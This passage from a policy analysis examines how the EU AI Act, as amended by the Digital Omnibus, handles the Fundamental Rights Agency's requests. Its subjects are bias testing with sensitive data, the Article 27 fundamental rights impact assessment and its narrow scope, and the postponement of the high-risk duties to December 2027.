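Articles 10 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems, and neither of the systems in the experiments clearly qualifies. FRA noted that the proposal's rule on feedback loops covered predictive policing about people but not software that predicts where crime will happen. The Act's final list of high-risk systems has the same gap. It includes police tools that assess the risk of a person offending or that profile people during an investigation, but not tools that predict where burglaries will happen. The negotiators added a ban, in Article 5(1)(d), on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. That ban also covers only predictions about individuals, so a police force could use the software that FRA simulated without the provider having to comply with Article 15(4).

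Forecasts about places could be treated more lightly than forecasts about individuals, because they often use no personal data and a patrol affects a resident less than being listed as a likely offender. But residents of a heavily patrolled district may face more stops and searches, and the simulation suggests that the forecasts for their district can stay wrong for years.

Software that detects offensive speech on social media is not on the list either, so the AI Act does not require the assessment that FRA requested for it. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that lawmakers adopted in October 2022, before FRA published its report, covers part of the request. It requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, and gives researchers a way to access their data. It does not require the same assessment from smaller platforms,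 or from a newspaper that uses such software to filter readers' comments.

### Sensitive data and the privacy objection

Testing whether a benefits system treats Roma claimants worse than others requires knowing which claimants are Roma. The speech experiment avoided this problem because the researchers could write the group term into the test sentences. Most administrative data contains no such word to change, and the bias works through proxies such as an address.

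The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. It allows exceptions, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law, but does not list bias detection among them. FRA concluded that it was unclear how far organisations could lawfully use such data to detect bias. The municipal official in FRA's 2020 study had already faced this problem.

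The objection to relaxing the prohibition is that data collected to test for discrimination can also be used to discriminate. A file recording who is Jewish, gay or disabled may leak, or an organisation may later use it for something else. The people most exposed to discrimination carry most of that risk, and they may not trust the organisation that asks for this information. Working out ethnicity from surnames avoids asking people, but it puts some of them in the wrong group and still produces sensitive information.

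Article 10(5) of the 2021 proposal allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to monitor, detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. FRA supported this and asked for limits on collection, storage, access and retention, together with guidance on proxies and on which characteristics to cover. The final Act of 2024 kept the permission and added detailed conditions:

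- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- the provider limits reuse and protects the data with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it;
- nobody else receives or accesses the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier;
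- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

These conditions address much of the privacy objection if providers follow them and supervisors check that they do. However, the ban on access by others, as written, would also prevent a provider from giving the data to an outside researcher who wanted to repeat the test.

FRA had written that users of AI systems might need to collect such data, but Article 10(5) covered only providers. The Digital Omnibus changed this. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called for stringent limits and for keeping the test of strict necessity.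 Lawmakers kept that test. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The new Article 4a replaces Article 10(5). The text from Osborne Clarke shows that it still lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to check for bias, and extends this permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. All the earlier conditions apply to them too. If no other data would be effective, a city could now use sensitive data to check a benefits model it had bought, and a platform could use it to check its speech filter.

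Article 4a does not require these additional organisations to look for bias. Article 10 does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but that duty does not yet apply because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements. Article 4a is among the Act's general provisions, which already apply, so for now the Act probably allows organisations to use sensitive data to test for bias without requiring them to run the tests.

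## The impact assessment and the agency's other requests in the final law

The 2021 proposal did not include the fundamental rights impact assessment that FRA had recommended in 2020. The negotiators added one as Article 27, but it applies to far fewer organisations than FRA had in mind.

### From the French Senate to Article 29a

On 20 April 2022 FRA gave evidence to the French Senate's European affairs committee. According to FRA's news item *French hearing on the fundamental rights impact of using AI*, the agency explained why impact assessments matter and what a comprehensive one could contain. It also said that AI can affect virtually all fundamental rights, and that research has to establish case by case which ones. The hearing was almost certainly about the EU proposal, since the committee deals with EU legislation, although the news item calls the bill "a draft French AI Act". France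 held the Council presidency at the time, but the Council's position of December 2022 contained no duty to carry out impact assessments.

Parliament's position of June 2023 added a fundamental rights impact assessment in a new Article 29a. Lawrence-Archer (2023) summarises the requirements in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion on the website of the campaign group Avaaz. Public and private deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the foreseeable impact on fundamental rights, the specific risks to marginalised and vulnerable people, and any harm to the environment. They would need a detailed plan for reducing the harm and could not use the system if no plan would work. All deployers except small and medium-sized firms would also have to inform the supervisory authority and, as far as possible, consult representatives of the people likely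 to be affected. Public authorities and the largest online platforms would have to publish a summary of the assessment.

Opponents argued that the article was redundant because data protection impact assessments already covered the risks, Article 9 required providers to manage them, and the bill required reports of serious incidents. Lawrence-Archer replied that a provider cannot know how each customer will use its system, and that incident reports come after the harm. The opinion also gives an example of harm that a data protection assessment can miss, in which a border agency uses AI to predict where unseaworthy boats will appear, based only on the routes of boats it has intercepted. The system processes no personal data, but people may drown if the agency accepts too high a risk of missing a boat.

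Some of the opinion's other examples support its case less well. One is software that uses anonymised crime statistics to direct police patrols. A duty limited to high-risk systems would not cover it either. Another is a program that only schedules job interviews, which the proposal would have classed as high-risk although it poses little danger to anyone's rights.

During the trilogue, Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and of national human rights institutions, urged the negotiators to adopt Parliament's version of the impact assessment. They warned against limiting the duty to the public sector and leaving companies to be covered by a planned directive on corporate due diligence, which required less information. The negotiators largely limited the duty to public services, but also applied it to two kinds of financial business.

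### What Article 27 requires

The text adopted in 2024, which the Commission's website reproduces in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, covers high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive areas, except critical infrastructure. The following deployers must carry out an assessment before they first use such a system:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services;
- organisations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, though not to detect financial fraud;
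- insurers that use AI to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The article does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A public hospital therefore does not need an assessment for diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

The assessment has six parts:

1. the deployer's processes in which it will use the system;
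2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. If it considers any of the six parts out of date, it must update the information. It must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act. The authority may waive this notification if it has allowed urgent use of a system for exceptional reasons such as public security. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the system's use.

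Many deployers will also need a data protection impact assessment. Under the 2024 text, the rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a more practical rule, under which the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them in. This saves work, but part of the rights assessment can now come from a weak data protection assessment.

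The sixth part is weaker than Parliament's version. Article 29a required a plan to reduce the harm before use, whereas Article 27 only requires the deployer to state what it will do once something has gone wrong. Article 27 also does not forbid use if the risks remain, or require the deployer to consult anyone. Recital 96, which helps to interpret the Act but creates no duty, states only that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate.

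The article also omits some items FRA wanted in every assessment, such as the system's legal basis and its accuracy for different groups, although providers must give deployers some information about that accuracy.

### A city, a bank and an employer

A city that buys software to score housing benefit applications and send doubtful ones to a caseworker, for example, must do the assessment because it is a public body. It would describe where the score is used in its procedure and how often the software runs, then identify who might be affected, perhaps self-employed people with irregular incomes or recent immigrants with short records. The harms could include late rent and false suspicion of fraud. The city would also have to explain who can overrule the score and how it will handle complaints and repay people it has wrongly refused. It must then notify the authority and enter a summary of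 the findings in the EU's public database.

A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must include the same six parts in its assessment and notify the authority, even though it is a private company, because the article explicitly covers credit scoring. It does not have to publish a summary, because only public authorities and those acting for them must register their use. If it later uses the model for a similar type of loan, it may rely on the first assessment.

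A private retailer that uses AI to rank job applications normally does not have to carry out an impact assessment under Article 27, although the software is high-risk. The retailer must still follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system and tell applicants that it is using the software. If the city used the same software to hire its own staff, it would have to carry out an assessment, so only the city's applicants would benefit from one.

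One reason for the narrower scope is that a benefits claimant cannot go to another office, while a job seeker can usually apply to other employers. Private employers also remain subject to equality, employment and data protection law, and Article 9 requires the provider to assess risks to fundamental rights. If thousands of small firms had to assess the same recruitment product, many would probably copy each other's answers, and the authorities could not read them all.

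These are better arguments for exempting small firms or minor tasks than for exempting nearly all private recruitment. An applicant rarely finds out why an employer's software ranked them low, which makes it hard to use equality law afterwards. The provider also does not know where a particular employer will set the cut-off or who will apply. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards" and calls for active participation in the assessments. Lasek-Markey and Hogan argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the Act identifies.

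### The director's seven points

FRA's director presented a wider set of requests on 26 September 2023, during the trilogue. O'Flaherty, in *Protecting Human Rights in the Digital Age*, a speech at the Institute of International and European Affairs in Dublin, addressed the drafters of both the AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI. He did not go through the bill article by article. He asked for:

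1. comprehensive law, with a broad definition of AI, that covers public bodies and companies of every size and protects all rights;
2. testing of high-risk systems for compatibility with human rights;
3. oversight by bodies with enough money, skills and human rights specialists;
4. a remedy for every violation;
5. transparency;
6. continuous dialogue, especially with civil society and national human rights institutions;
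7. a challenge to the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

O'Flaherty said that checking a product "on the day it leaves the factory" is not enough. He said organisations have to test it where they use it, and keep testing it because feedback loops can amplify errors. Article 27 meets the demand for testing in use by requiring some deployers to carry out an assessment. It only partly meets the demand for repeated testing, because deployers themselves judge whether anything has changed enough to need an update.

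Developers had told him they could not explain how their systems reached good results. He replied that they could at least disclose what they had done, which data they had used and how they had tested them. He reminded those who cited national security that judges already oversee secret services without revealing their secrets.

On innovation, he asked for proof that human rights rules hold companies back, and recommended controlled trials, known as sandboxes, as long as they did not lower standards. He was "firmly of the view" that trustworthy AI would win in the long run, but he gave no evidence for this either.

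The table compares the other requests with the final Act.

| Request | Adopted text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that infer how to produce outputs from their input | The boundary with ordinary software is unclear |
| Public and private bodies | The Act binds both, including small firms | Most private deployers have no duty under Article 27; purely military and national security uses are exempt |
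| Oversight with rights expertise | Article 77 lets public rights bodies obtain documents and, in some cases, request technical tests | It guarantees them no extra money or staff |
| Remedies | Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority; Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions | Neither article provides compensation |
| Transparency | Article 71 creates a public database of high-risk systems | Police, migration, asylum and border entries are not public |
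| Dialogue | Article 67 sets up an advisory forum with a permanent seat for FRA | The forum can only advise |

The Digital Omnibus has since changed Article 77 so that rights bodies must send requests for documents to the market surveillance authority, which has to answer without undue delay. They can still ask a company directly where other laws give them that power.

FRA had also warned in its annual Fundamental Rights Report for 2023 that narrowing the definition could unduly limit the protection the Act offers.

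### Evidence of the agency's influence

FRA's recommendation came before the duty and may have influenced it, but other organisations wanted the same thing. Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments* reports on an open letter from Amnesty International, Access Now, EDRi and others, dated two days after O'Flaherty's speech. Equality bodies and human rights institutions also campaigned for the duty. Parliament had already adopted Article 29a before O'Flaherty spoke, so his speech could at most have helped to defend it.

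FRA's research reached the negotiators partly through a statement by Equinet and ENNHRI. The statement cites the agency's evidence from 2019 and 2020 on the harm that biometric identification can do, but its passage on impact assessments quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor instead. Recital 96, which explains the purpose of Article 27, does not mention FRA, and no known statement by a negotiator credits the agency with the impact assessment duty.

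The agency's permanent seat on the advisory forum is firmer evidence that lawmakers valued its expertise. The seat does not show that they took any particular rule from the agency, since the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations also have permanent seats.

FRA probably helped to make the idea of an impact assessment respectable and gave its supporters research to cite. It seems to have had less influence on the final wording. The agency wanted the assessment to be mandatory for the private sector too, but the negotiators rejected most of that.

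### The 2025 interviews

FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, examined what organisations were doing before the duty applied. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, researchers held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The systems studied included software for identifying asylum seekers' origins from their speech, testing children's reading, ranking job applicants, predicting prisoners' behaviour and helping to assess social insurance claims. Eighteen members of the public also took part in focus groups or interviews.

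None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. As in 2020, they concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. They were more aware of discrimination than the earlier interviewees, but this did not always lead to action. One organisation that used AI in recruitment had measured bias by sex and age but did not introduce any new measures or policies afterwards. A provider said that too few customers had asked about fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines.

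Interviewees also overlooked the rights most relevant to their work. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Yet several people in education knew that their software could misjudge a child's reading. For example, a system that tracks eye movements may not work properly for children with dyslexia or poor sight. One school system sent parents a letter describing its AI analyses as "completely objective".

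Many relied on human oversight to prevent harm. FRA warned that people may accept a system's output too readily, and that oversight cannot be the only safeguard. It recommended guidance with practical examples for each high-risk area, and independent supervision by bodies with enough resources, because self-assessment alone is not reliable.

The report also found disagreement over which systems the Act covers. One provider in recruitment thought that the definition encouraged companies to say they used only "regression tools", established statistical methods that estimate how one factor varies with others, rather than AI. FRA's 2022 experiments had shown that such tools can also discriminate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some long-established methods for speeding up mathematical optimisation, including certain uses of regression. FRA considered the wording unclear and asked for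 a broad interpretation.

Article 6(3) exempts an AI system in a sensitive area from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, and they must document the decision and register the system.

Some interviewees disagreed about the classification of the same system. One thought that a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, but the Act does not use that test. FRA described how speech analysis in an asylum case might look merely preparatory. If it identified the wrong dialect and nobody corrected the mistake, the authorities could conclude that the applicant was lying about their origin. The agency wanted the exemption to be read narrowly and the Commission to consider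 deleting parts of it if providers abused them. Equinet and ENNHRI had made a similar objection during the trilogue, warning that developers would have an incentive to play down risks.

The interviews do not show how well Article 27 works, because nobody had to comply with it yet and many interviewees were waiting for guidance. The sample is small and not representative. Still, the results make it doubtful that deployers will produce useful assessments without help, and several interviewees asked for templates and training. When the report came out, the AI Office was still preparing the Article 27 template with FRA's assistance, which gives the agency a direct part in deciding which questions deployers will have to answer.

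### The new date for Article 27

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed it, along with the other duties for high-risk systems in the listed areas, to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Commission had wanted to link the start to its own decision that standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed date instead.

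FRA's new director, Sirpa Rautio, welcomed simpler rules, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights", in the press release for the agency's December 2025 report (FRA, 2025). The report urged organisations to start preparing regardless of the delay. Civil society groups were more critical. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the amendment should never have been proposed and that it weakens the Act. *AI Omnibus*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), warns that providers may rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the rules start.

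The Act's transitional rules give them a reason to do so. For systems already on the market when the duties begin, the requirements generally apply only after a significant change in design. The Omnibus clarified that this rule also covers later copies of the same model. A bank could therefore probably keep using an older credit-scoring model without ever carrying out the assessment. Public authorities must eventually comply, but a city that already screens benefit claims with AI may have until 2 August 2030.
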